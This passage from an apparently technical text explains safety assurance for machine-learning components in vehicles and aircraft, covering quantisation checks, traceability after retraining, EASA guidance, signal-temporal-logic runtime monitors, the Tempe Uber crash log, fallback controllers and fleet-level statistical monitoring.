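Reduced precision, or quantisation, has a larger effect. To store a weight w as a whole number q between −127 and 127, a converter chooses a step size s and calculates

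q = round(w / s), so that w ≈ s · q.

For weights between −1 and 1, s is 1/127, or about 0.008, and each weight can be off by up to 0.004. Suppose a unit multiplies 1,000 inputs of size 1 by their weights and adds up the results. If all the rounding errors point the same way, the sum is off by 3.9. If the errors are random, it is typically off by about 0.07. The guaranteed bound of 3.9 is about 50 times the typical error, and the bound grows from layer to layer, so it is rarely useful for showing that a large network still gives the same answers.

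Engineers therefore compare the two versions on the same inputs. In the stop-sign example, the developers train the model with TensorFlow, but the car needs the lighter TensorFlow Lite, which reduces the precision of the weights. Paterson and colleagues require the developers to repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware and show that the converted model still meets the component's safety requirements.

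They can also count disagreements between the original and converted models on unlabelled images, as they would for a retrained model. If the two models agree on all of 3,000 independent images, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that conversion adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate.

The disagreements will mostly involve scores near the detection threshold. SMIRK reports a pedestrian when the detector's confidence reaches 0.448, so a small numerical change can turn a score of 0.450 into a miss but will not change the result for a score of 0.9. Scores near the threshold tend to belong to difficult objects and may stay there for many frames in a row. The comparison should therefore include whole sequences and report results for difficult conditions separately.

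Speed also has to be tested again. SMIRK must process ten images per second, or one every 100 milliseconds. In the simulator it took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, but that figure is for the computer used in the tests. Borg and colleagues also point out that a real vehicle would need the software written in a more suitable language than Python.

Generated code can make this last part of the chain traceable again. In 2022, Iryna De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues presented ACETONE, a tool that turns a trained network into C code simple enough for engineers to calculate its longest running time. Engineers can trace each loop in this code to one layer of the network and check that it performs the right calculation. These checks show that the program reproduces the trained model, including its mistakes.

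### What engineers must redo after a change

With ordinary software, trace links limit the work needed after a change. In the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Sahar Kokaly of General Motors describes a method that marks the parts of an ISO 26262 safety case affected by a change to the system. The method is more precise if the links connect smaller parts and record which changes matter. For example, engineers need not review a safety argument again just because a variable was renamed.

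Neither improvement helps much inside a neural network, because retraining can change the network's answer to any input. The smallest unit engineers can usefully link to is therefore a complete version of the model. They can still use the links to tell which work done before and after training remains valid, as the table shows.

| Change | What remains valid | What engineers must redo |
|---|---|---|
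| Corrected label in the test data | Requirements and model | Every result that used the image |
| New converter, compiler or processor | Trained model and its test results | Comparison of the two versions, timing and integration tests |
| Retraining on the same data | Requirements and data checks | All model tests, conversion and integration tests |
| New or corrected training data | Requirements | Data checks, retraining and everything after it |
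| Different camera | Hazard analysis and most vehicle requirements | Check that the old images are still representative, and usually everything after that |
| Wider ODD | Only what does not depend on the old conditions | Hazard analysis, rates and everything derived from them |

Suppose that SMIRK's developers add images of construction workers to the training set to reduce the misses. They would then have to test the new model on other pedestrians as well as construction workers, because it may do worse on children, for example. They would also have to retrain the autoencoder, which learned from the same training set, and choose a new confidence threshold to replace 0.448. If they took the new images from the verification set, they would need a new verification figure, because the model would have trained on some of the images used to calculate the old one.

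To make this possible, developers have to store the exact data, training program, settings and random starting values with each version of the weights. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a difference between two models comes from the new images or from chance.

### What aviation authorities propose

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general specifications in the first to the separate fields of aviation regulation.

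The proposal builds on EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which describes "learning assurance", EASA's counterpart to development assurance for trained models. Applicants write and validate requirements for the part of the system that contains the model. They also define that part's ODD as a set of parameters and trace these to the operating conditions of the whole system. For the runway-sign detector, applicants would have to define "low visibility" as a range in metres.

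The concept paper calls for data requirements on accuracy, resolution, annotation, completeness and representativeness, and on the independence of the training and test sets. Applicants must be able to trace data from their origin through every processing step. They must also identify each conversion of the model after training, check its effect on behaviour and performance, and assess differences between the computer used for training and the one on the aircraft.

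The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are drafting a more detailed industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its target date is 31 December 2026, so details may still change. The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It adds a layer for machine learning between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware.

The central document in this layer is the model description, which must define the trained network precisely enough for another team to implement it. It includes the weights, the operations and the order of execution. It also specifies whether the implementation must reproduce the model exactly or may approximate it within stated limits. The implementing team can then follow DO-178C, treating the description much like low-level requirements.

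This leaves one gap in traceability, between the model's requirements and its description. Engineers can trace system requirements down to the model's requirements, and code back up to the model description. They cannot trace the model's requirements to individual weights, so the evidence has to come from data, tests and, for some properties of small networks, proofs. An applicant who meets every documentation requirement still has to show that this evidence is strong enough for the failure rate the fault tree allows.

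### Links that are complete but empty

A sceptic could object that all this produces tidy tables and says nothing about how the vehicle behaves. SMIRK offers support for that view. Its published matrix lists twelve machine-learning requirements and links ten of them to data requirements, but a close reading turns up several oddities:

- The text lists 20 data requirements and the matrix only 19. The missing one requires the data to include negative examples, meaning images without a pedestrian.
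- The requirement to reject unfamiliar objects has links to the balance of genders and ages in the data, which has little to do with recognising a cone.
- Four different robustness requirements, including those on pose, size and appearance, have exactly the same seven links. The matrix therefore gives no clue as to which images test which requirement.

Reviewers from the participating organisations had formally inspected both the requirements and the data specification. Human checking does not guarantee correct results in ordinary software either. Bhushan Chitre and colleagues, in the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues, describe an earlier experiment in which people corrected automatically generated trace links. The researchers had expected the corrections to improve the links, but the results did not support this.

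The objection is right that a link is only a claim that two things belong together, but outsiders could not have found these faults without the links. The conflict between 1% and 3% is visible because Borg and colleagues published both the requirement and the test that refers to it. Outsiders could likewise find the errors in Shahbeigi and colleagues' lane-centring figures because sources were recorded.

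Developers can also test the claim behind a link. Software can compare the limit in each requirement with the limit in its test, which would have caught SMIRK's discrepancy. To find out whether certain training images have the effect a link implies, developers can train the model without them and measure the difference. SMIRK's developers found that images containing a cylinder, only 0.23% of their development images, were essential for teaching the detector to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. That finding ties a group of images to a behaviour, which the crosses in the matrix cannot do. Engineers can also generate a runtime monitor from the requirement itself, so that it checks the limit they wrote.

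## Checking a runtime trace against a requirement

A monitor can check a requirement only if the runtime trace contains every quantity in the requirement. Engineers have to choose what to record before they know which drive they will want to examine.

### What the recording has to contain

The table shows what engineers need in order to check four requirements, most of them from earlier sections.

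| Requirement | In the trace | From another source |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe following distance | Gap, speeds of both cars | Independent measurement of the gap |
| Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m | Detections in every frame, the car's position | True positions of the signs |
| Lateral error not above 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row | Estimated position in every frame | True position in the lane |
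| Start braking within 0.5 s of a cut-in | Times of detection, brake command and actual braking | Time at which the other car crossed the line |

All the times must come from synchronised clocks. If the camera's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead of the brake controller's, a response that took 0.6 seconds appears to take 0.4 and so appears to meet a half-second limit. Engineers also need to store the software and model versions with the trace.

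### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distances and speeds. Its formulas combine comparisons, such as "gap ≥ 43.2 m", with "not", "and", "or" and time operators. For example, "always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and "eventually within one second" requires it to hold at least once during the next second.

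The safe distance of 43.2 metres, which the RSS formula gave for two cars at 20 m/s, can serve as an example. A strict rule and a more tolerant one are:

always (gap ≥ 43.2)

always (gap < 43.2 → eventually within 1 s, gap ≥ 43.2)

Like the earlier cut-in rule, the tolerant one gives the car time to restore a gap that has become too short.

A monitor can report more than pass or fail. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that calculates a robustness value, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

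- "gap ≥ 43.2" scores gap − 43.2;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" the higher;
- "always" takes the lowest score in its interval, and "eventually" the highest.

Suppose the trace contains these seven gaps.

| Time, s | Gap, m | Gap − 43.2 | Highest score within the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | +6.8 | +6.8 |
| 0.5 | 46 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| 1.0 | 44 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
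| 1.5 | 42 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 2.0 | 41 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| 2.5 | 43 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| 3.0 | 45 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

The whole trace scores −2.2 metres on the strict rule, the lowest value in the third column. The tolerant rule fails at 1.5 seconds because the gap is too short at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. It holds at 2.0 and 2.5 seconds because the gap is long enough again at 3.0 seconds. The whole trace scores −0.2 metres on the tolerant rule, the lowest value in the last column.

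A gap 20 centimetres longer at 2.5 seconds would have satisfied the tolerant rule. The score measures only distance, so it does not reflect that the car restored the gap half a second late. Scores in different units also need scaling before a monitor combines them, since "and" would otherwise compare metres with metres per second.

The fixed limit of 43.2 metres is a simplification. The gap shrinks by 4 metres in the first half-second, so the rear car is about 8 m/s faster than the leader. If the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the leader at 12 m/s, the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 59.2 metres, and the rear car was too close from the start. A real monitor therefore needs both speeds and must recalculate the limit at each step.

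A trace can also satisfy a rule without testing it. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer every request within five time units. If nobody makes a request, the rule holds no matter how badly the system would have responded. Their library can separate inputs from outputs and report such cases as vacuous. A rule about following distance is also vacuous on an empty road, so engineers should count how often a drive tested each rule.

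Some requirements cannot be expressed in STL. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness value for a more expressive language and presents a prototype that calculates it while a system runs.

### How a perception error hides a violation

Suppose the gaps in the table are correct, but the perception system overestimates every distance by 3 metres. The trace then contains 53, 49, 47, 45, 44, 46 and 48 metres. It passes both rules, and its score on the strict one is +0.8 instead of −2.2. The planner uses the same wrong distances, so the car doesn't brake for the short gap either.

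The robustness value helps if engineers know how large the error can be. If every recorded gap is off by at most e metres, the lowest or highest score is off by at most e. A score above +e therefore proves that the car kept the rule, and a score below −e proves that it broke it. With an error of up to 3 metres, scores of +0.8 and −2.2 are both inconclusive. Raising the limit to 46.2 metres would catch every true violation but would also cause false alarms. With accurate measurements, for example, the harmless gaps at 0.5 and 1.0 seconds would count as violations.

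A more accurate reference resolves more of these cases. Engineers can fit test cars with precise positioning equipment. They can also correct earlier frames using later ones, in which an object is closer and easier to measure. Neither method helps if the perception system never detected the leader and the trace contains no raw sensor data. The trace then has no gap to check, so the rule passes.

### From a written requirement to a running monitor

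Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous for a program to interpret. With NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), they write in restricted English with separate fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. The tolerant rule might become "Whenever gap < 43.2 the car shall within 1 second satisfy gap >= 43.2". Each field has a fixed meaning, so FRET can translate the sentence into temporal logic automatically.

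A live monitor cannot look one second ahead, so it has to wait for the second to pass. Yamaguchi and colleagues rewrite such formulas to refer only to the past. With samples every half-second, the tolerant rule becomes a simple test:

alarm at time t if the gaps at t, t − 0.5 and t − 1 are all below 43.2.

A program needs to store only three values to run this test. In the example, it raises the alarm at 2.5 seconds for the violation that began at 1.5 seconds.

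Copilot, another NASA tool, generates such programs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and calls for heat when the average is below 18°C. An engineer writes this as equations on streams, which are sequences of values over time, and Copilot turns them into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. The engineer must also choose values for the time before the first reading. The thermostat starts with five readings of 19.5°C, which don't trigger a call for heat. If the gap monitor started with zeros, one short gap at the beginning of a drive would set off the alarm.

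RTLola is a similar language that researchers have used mainly on aircraft. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) develops a monitor that detects other aircraft near a drone's flight path. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues use the language for unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. They check the RTLola equations for consistency and resource use before flight, then translate them into a circuit on a configurable chip.

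The aircraft maker Volocopter used RTLola monitors on log files, in simulated flights and on real test flights. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the rules stayed stable throughout development, but each environment supplied the data differently. The developers therefore put an adapter between the data and the monitor so they could use the same rules in every environment.

### Translating requirements with a language model

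In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can translate requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds. They used 79 production requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the Sun after it has lost its orientation. Experts translated 76 by hand and excluded the other three, which were general summaries that contained nothing to check.

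The system looks up technical terms in a dictionary built mainly from the software's interface tables. A language model then rewrites each requirement to fit a fixed template, and ordinary rules convert the rewritten requirement into a formula. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, the best of the three models tested.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Formula for an uncheckable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
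| Complete system | 67 | 9 | 3 |
| Without the dictionary | 53 | 23 | 1 |
| Without the templates | 41 | 35 | 3 |

The complete system produced 79 formulas, 85% of them correct, and covered 88% of the 76 checkable requirements. GPT-4o alone got 27 right, and the best existing tool got 46.

Typical errors were confusing similarly named variables and leaving out a condition or a time. One requirement is that the satellite must immediately switch to its star tracker if it loses its navigation signal for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode. An existing tool dropped the 12.8 seconds and changed "immediately" to "eventually", so a satellite that switched an hour later would pass. The description of the new system contains a similar error. It translates "continuously for 44.8 s" as a counter above 44.8 in one place and a counter of at most 44.8 in another. A monitor built on the second version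 would treat the condition as met during the first 44.8 seconds instead of after them.

The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Engineers would still have to review every formula, since a wrong one can look as plausible as a right one. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, likewise accepts using language models to draft rules but wants formal methods to generate and enforce the monitors.

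### Checking the monitor itself

A faulty monitor can miss violations or crash the computer it shares with other software. Scott and colleagues distinguish validation, which checks whether the monitor enforces what the engineers intended, from verification, which checks whether the generated code matches the monitor's definition.

For each monitor, CopilotVerifier converts the Copilot equations and the C code into logical formulas that describe one time step. A solver then proves that if the stored values match before the step, they match after it, and both versions raise the same alarms. Since the values also match at the start, the two versions agree for any number of steps. The tool also proves either that the C code cannot crash or that it crashes only where the original equations would.

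Because CopilotVerifier checks each generated program, its developers did not have to prove the whole compiler correct, and they finished it in just under a year. It uncovered several errors in Copilot. In one, the sign function in the C code returned 1 for zero, whereas Copilot defines the result as 0. A monitor that used this function to detect a growing gap would have reported a constant gap as growing. CopilotVerifier analyses an intermediate form of the compiled code, so the final translation into processor instructions needs separate evidence.

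No such proof can find a mistake in the rule itself. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, monitor a neural network that guides a simulated aircraft along the centre line of a runway. One rule is meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts longer than ten seconds. The published formula is

always (|heading error| > 10° until, within 9 s, |heading error| ≤ 8°).

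"Until" requires the first condition to hold at every moment before the second one does. At a heading error of 9°, neither holds, so the formula fails at once, for an error smaller than the one it is meant to catch. The intended rule is closer to

always (|heading error| > 10° → eventually within 9 s, |heading error| ≤ 8°).

Engineers can find such mistakes by running the monitor on short invented traces with known answers, such as one with a constant error of 9°.

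### Monitors for traffic law

Researchers have also run monitors on recordings of ordinary traffic. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (2024), Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested rules from six articles of Chinese traffic law on 53,761 trajectories from highways and 30,953 from intersections. Their monitor determines which articles apply to the current situation and then checks only those.

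Vague wording in the law was a bigger obstacle than computing time. One article forbids driving on a lane line, but every lane change crosses one. In 99.04% of the recorded cases, vehicles spent no more than six seconds on the line. If that share applies to the 1,753 complete lane changes, a six-second limit would flag about 17 of them. It is unclear from the recordings whether those drivers broke the law or just changed lanes slowly.

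Yu and colleagues designed the monitor for law enforcement, so they prefer missing some violations to wrongly accusing drivers. They also base limits on how most people drive, which makes the results easier to defend, but means a dangerous habit can pass if it is common enough. In a commercial vehicle on the road, the monitor took about 1.3 milliseconds per calculation, so ten calculations a second would use about 1.3% of the computer's time.

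In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive the rules and then monitored 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic in 15 scenarios. Seventeen of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians on crosswalks.

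Experts confirmed the monitor's results. But the researchers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the figures do not measure how often these systems break the law in normal driving. Because the traffic was virtual, the monitor also had the exact positions of other road users. On an ordinary road, it would depend on perception, with the errors described above.

### The recording of the Tempe crash

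On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published an extract from the car's log in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed, mph | Classified as | Predicted path | System's response |
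|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the next lane in turn | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
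| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The system detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

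The logged speeds show roughly when the car could still have stopped. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the collision, the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time within these limits.

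It then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had intended, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to intervene. After that second, the system was designed to brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With those settings, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph.

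The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

A monitor that checked the log against Uber's own design would have found little wrong, since the system waited, sounded the alert and planned to slow down as specified. A rule about giving way to pedestrians would have passed vacuously because the log contained no pedestrian. A rule about objects in the car's predicted path would have been triggered only in the last 1.5 seconds.

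A rule that does not depend on the classification could have reacted earlier. It might require the car to slow down whenever an object near its lane changes class twice within two seconds. The log meets that condition 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. But this rule was written in hindsight, and measuring how often it would slow the car for no reason would require many uneventful recordings.

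Investigators also could not tell from the log whether the car had begun to slow before the operator took over, because of a communication delay. Recording the braking command and the actual braking separately, on the same clock, would have settled this.

Uber replayed the recorded sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay shows that the changes address this crash, but it is weak evidence about other crashes because the developers knew about this one when they changed the software.

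### Switching to a simpler controller

While a vehicle is driving, a monitor can trigger a switch to a backup controller as well as record a violation. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, such as a trained model, normally drives, and a simpler one that engineers have verified takes over when the monitor detects danger. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with a second set of controls.

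They built such a system for a one-tenth-scale model car. At each step, the system calculates every position the car could reach within a short time if it followed the complex controller's command. If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or another car's possible positions, the safety controller takes over. The method works with any complex controller because it considers only the effects of the commands. However, it assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction. If that car brakes at 8 m/s², it will be 4 metres short of the predicted position after one second and 16 metres short after two.

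The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still prevent harm. In the following-distance example, the alarm for the tolerant rule comes at 2.5 seconds, when the car has already been too close for a second. A predictive monitor could act at 0.5 seconds, because the gap has just shrunk from 50 to 46 metres and at that pace would be 42 metres at 1.0 seconds. The actual gap at 1.0 seconds was 44 metres, and it became too short only at 1.5 seconds. If it had levelled off at 44 metres, the switch would have been unnecessary.

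Trained models can also make such predictions. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) compares several forecasting networks that predict safety violations in simulated taxiing and driving. A monitor of this kind needs its own limits on misses and false alarms.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes an architecture for runtime assurance, which means keeping a system safe during operation by monitoring it and intervening. An architecture by He and colleagues is based on this standard. Its monitor reads the neural network's outputs and other aircraft data, and can also use more trustworthy sources such as a redundant sensor. If the monitor detects a violation, a switch replaces the network with a fallback, which may estimate the position from earlier movement or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. The monitor typically runs once or ten times per second. At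 one check per second, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots can travel 15 metres before the monitor detects a problem.

The threshold determines how often the fallback takes over. In the researchers' simulations, almost no run stayed within 30 feet of the centre line and about half stayed within 40 feet. A 30-foot threshold would trigger the fallback on nearly every run, while a much wider one could let the aircraft leave the runway.

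Always using the simpler controller would avoid the choice, but the vehicle would lose the abilities that the complex one provides. Needless switching can also be dangerous. Suppose a monitor checks a car ten times per second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, making the car brake needlessly 3.6 times per hour. If one such braking in 100,000 leads to a severe or fatal injury, the risk is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 480 times BMW's illustrative limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole system. To keep this risk to a tenth of that limit, the car could brake needlessly at most once in about 1,300 hours.

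Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting until several checks in a row agree, but the wait leaves less distance to stop. In Tempe, Uber's car travelled almost 19 metres during its one-second delay. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

A fallback also has to work alongside the main system. The car in Tempe had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash and left Volvo's system on.

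### What one recording can establish

The result of a check can depend on how often the system records. The trace in the example fails the tolerant rule, but it would pass with half as many samples. If it contained only the gaps at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds (50, 44, 41 and 45 metres), the gap at 2 seconds would be too short, but the next recorded gap would be long enough.

If engineers know how fast a value can change, they can calculate how far it could have moved between samples. If the gap can change by up to 10 m/s and is sampled every half second, it can fall up to 2.5 metres below the average of two neighbouring samples. Between the recorded 46 and 44 metres, it could therefore have fallen to 42.5 metres, which is below the limit. With ten samples per second, the possible drop below the average shrinks to half a metre. A monitor should also report missing samples as unknown, because treating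 them as harmless would make a drive with a failed sensor appear safe.

A single trace can prove that a car broke a rule containing "always" if the measurements are accurate enough. It cannot prove in the same way that the car exceeds a permitted failure probability. A car that is allowed to fail in three cut-ins per million will sometimes fail, so a recording of one failure is compatible with that limit. If the recording is a random sample of 1,000 cut-ins, the failure is strong evidence that the car exceeds the limit, because a car that meets it would have at most a 0.3% chance of failing even once. But this calculation does not apply when engineers examine a recording because something went wrong, as they often do. To test the probability, they have to pool many recordings, including uneventful drives, and count the cut-ins that the car handled correctly as well as its failures.

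## Checking requirements across a fleet and over time

Suppose a fleet of automated cars drives 10,000 hours a month, and a monitor in each car checks the tolerant following-distance rule, which allows one second to restore a gap that has become too short. The safety case permits at most 2 violations per 1,000 hours, so a fleet at the limit would average 20 a month. This month the monitors record 31 violations. The developer has to decide whether the cars have become worse or the increase is due to chance.

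### Deciding whether a rise is real

If violations occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k violations is

P(k) = mᵏ · e⁻ᵐ / k!,

where m is the expected number. For m = 20, the probability of 31 or more is about 1.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 21.1 to 44.0, or 2.1 to 4.4 violations per 1,000 hours. The whole interval lies above the limit, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for this one month.

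The conclusion is weaker if the developer checks every month, because a fleet exactly at the limit would then have a 15% chance of reaching 31 at least once in a year. A company that monitored 50 such indicators, all at their limits, would get about eight false alarms a year.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The developer chooses an acceptable rate, here 2 per 1,000 hours, and a rate that the test should detect, here 4. After N violations in T thousand hours, the score is

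N · ln(4/2) − (4 − 2) · T = 0.693 · N − 2T.

The score rises with each violation and falls with each hour driven. For error probabilities of about 1% in both directions, the test raises an alarm at +4.6 and accepts the lower rate at −4.6. After the first month the score is 0.693 × 31 − 20 = 1.5, so the test continues. If there are 34 more violations in the second month, the score reaches 0.693 × 65 − 40 = 5.1 and the developer has to act.

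At a true rate of 4, the alarm would come after about 5,800 hours on average, or 18 days. A test of fixed length with the same error probabilities would need about 16,000 hours. For permanent monitoring, engineers can reset the score to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that earlier good results do not hide a later problem. Such a test will eventually raise a false alarm, and its threshold determines how often false alarms occur.

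Engineers should also count encounters, because violations can rise when traffic changes, even if the cars respond as they did before. At 0.1 dangerous cut-ins per hour, the fleet would encounter about 1,000 a month, and 20 violations would mean that the cars fail in 2% of them. If there were 1,550 cut-ins this month, 31 violations would also be a 2% failure rate.

Violations also tend to cluster, because every car in the fleet runs the same software. If each cause produces four violations, the typical variation around 20 doubles from 4.5 to 8.9, so a count of 31 is not unusual. Sorting violations by place can reveal a shared cause. If 12 of the 31 happened at one set of roadworks, the other 19 are within the limit, and the developer needs to deal with one location.

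Werling and colleagues describe how BMW can deactivate its system on particular road sections where field monitoring data indicate a problem. This protects customers faster than a new model could, since retraining means repeating the tests. The weakness remains, though, and the next roadworks with the same layout may cause the same violations before BMW deactivates the system there.

### Indicators tied to a claim

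UL 4600 calls such measurements safety performance indicators (SPIs). The American standards organisation UL first published this standard for the safety cases of autonomous products in 2020. An SPI has a threshold and belongs to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The table gives examples based on figures from earlier sections.

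| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | If it crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins occur at most 0.1 times per hour | Cut-ins per hour | The limit on failures per cut-in is too loose |
| The car breaks the following-distance rule at most twice per 1,000 hours | Violations per 1,000 hours | The planner or perception is worse than claimed |
| At most 0.05% of images come from outside the intended conditions | Share of such images | The permitted error rate within those conditions is too high |
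| Two sensors rarely miss the same car | Joint misses, found with a third sensor | The fault tree multiplied probabilities that were not independent |

Average speed and passenger ratings are SPIs only if a safety claim depends on them. A single counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens, but checking a claim about a rate requires a statistical test such as the one above. For a claim about a rate, the safety case should therefore include the test as well as the threshold.

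Crash counts arrive too late for this purpose. At BMW's illustrative limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour, the example fleet would have one such injury every 111 years on average. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, the first would still take 11 years on average. Crashes accumulate faster across a fleet the size of Waymo's, but people have already been hurt by the time there are enough crashes to be useful.

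Near misses are more frequent than crashes, but their link to crashes needs evidence. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two near-miss measures, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The data came from SHRP2, a large US study of volunteers driving their own cars, and contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance separated crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

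A measure with a value of 0.88 might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal drives. If one drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one flagged drive in 25,000 would end in a crash. The measure could still be useful for comparing months if the ratio of near misses to crashes stays the same. A software update can change that ratio. If the new version keeps longer gaps but still fails to recognise overturned trucks, near misses will fall while the worst crashes continue. In addition, the drivers in SHRP2 were human, whereas an automated car that never detects an obstacle may crash into it without any earlier near miss.

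### Watching the assumptions

The earlier derivations used pre-launch rates, which fleet data can replace. This month the fleet met 0.155 dangerous cut-ins per hour, up from the pre-launch rate of 0.1, so the developer can lower the permitted failure probability to 1.9 per million cut-ins without waiting for a failure.

Engineers also need to track changes in the mix of inputs. The invented sign detector from the first section had a failure probability of about 0.0002 with 1% of images foggy. If that share grows to 5%, the same formula gives 0.0006. Engineers can make this update from weather records without labeling the new images. But the update assumes that the error rate within fog is unchanged, so they still need to label a random sample from time to time.

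This update requires only weather records, not labels for the new images. But it is accurate only if the error rate in fog has not changed, so engineers still need to label a random sample from time to time.

The method of Kläs and colleagues for the German stop-sign component accounts for a different kind of drift, a change in how often the component is used outside its intended conditions, because it counts every image from outside those conditions as a failure. Suppose tests have shown a miss rate of at most 0.14% within the intended conditions, and position data from the fleet then shows that drivers cross the border into France more often than expected, so the share of images from outside the conditions is 0.12% instead of 0.05%. The risk estimate rises from 0.19% to 0.14% + 0.12% = 0.26%, above the limit of 0.2%. The developer can restrict where the component works, improve it, or test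 it on French signs so that those images no longer count as failures.

Position data will not reveal a redesigned sign or a new type of headlight glare. To detect such changes, Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues proposed SafeML in 2020, which measures the statistical distance between training data and recent inputs. A growing distance suggests lower accuracy and can trigger a request for more data or a handover to a person. The distance is only indirect evidence of risk, because a harmless change in camera exposure can increase it greatly, while a dangerous change, such as a small sticker on a sign, barely affects it.

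### How airlines use flight data

Airlines have pooled recordings in this way for decades. In flight-data monitoring, an airline runs programs that search the recorded data from routine flights for exceedances, such as a steep bank near the ground or an approach that is too fast. International rules require this monitoring for large aeroplanes, but it is voluntary in the United States. Analysts look for patterns across flights, such as a runway where crews often descend too late, and the airline can then change its training or ask for a different procedure.

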